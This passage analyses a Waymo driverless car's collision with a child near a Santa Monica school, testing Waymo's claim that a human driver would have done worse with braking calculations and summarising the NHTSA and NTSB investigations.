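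The difference is large, since a car carries more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. It is also plausible. If the driverless car and the human driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the driverless car only has to start about 0.3 seconds earlier to produce that difference, and a computer that monitors every direction can easily gain that much time.

But the model gives the human driver the same starting speed as the car. A careful driver might have gone slower past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time, and choosing a speed is part of driving. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Braking equally hard over a given distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever speed it starts from. For the Waymo car, that amount was at least:

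17² − 6² = 253

The same car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had begun braking at the same spot at 15 mph, since 15² is only 225. For the modelled human, who reacts more slowly, the amount is 17² − 14² = 93. At 11 mph, that human would have hit her at about 5 mph, no harder than the Waymo car did, and at a slightly lower speed would have avoided her.

Waymo's estimate may well be right about reactions, but it leaves open whether a careful person would have done better. Most people might not have, since the speed limit at that spot was 25 mph and many parents in a hurry probably drive faster than 17 mph. Nobody has published how fast people drive on that street when children are arriving.

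The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the published facts do not establish it. The car had recently turned out of a junction, and even gentle acceleration would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in those 40 feet.

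Because the girl was injured, this crash should be one of the seven pedestrian crashes in Waymo's figures. It counts the same there as a collision at 14 mph or one that no driver could have avoided.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January. According to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given the time of day, the school and the children nearby, a question that Waymo's model does not cover. It is also examining how the cars are meant to behave around schools, whether they keep to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had driven through a school zone, but the public copy of Waymo's reply does not show the numbers.

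The NTSB is investigating separately and plans to recommend safety measures. Its preliminary report, released on 3 March, gives no probable cause, and neither agency had announced a conclusion by autumn 2026.
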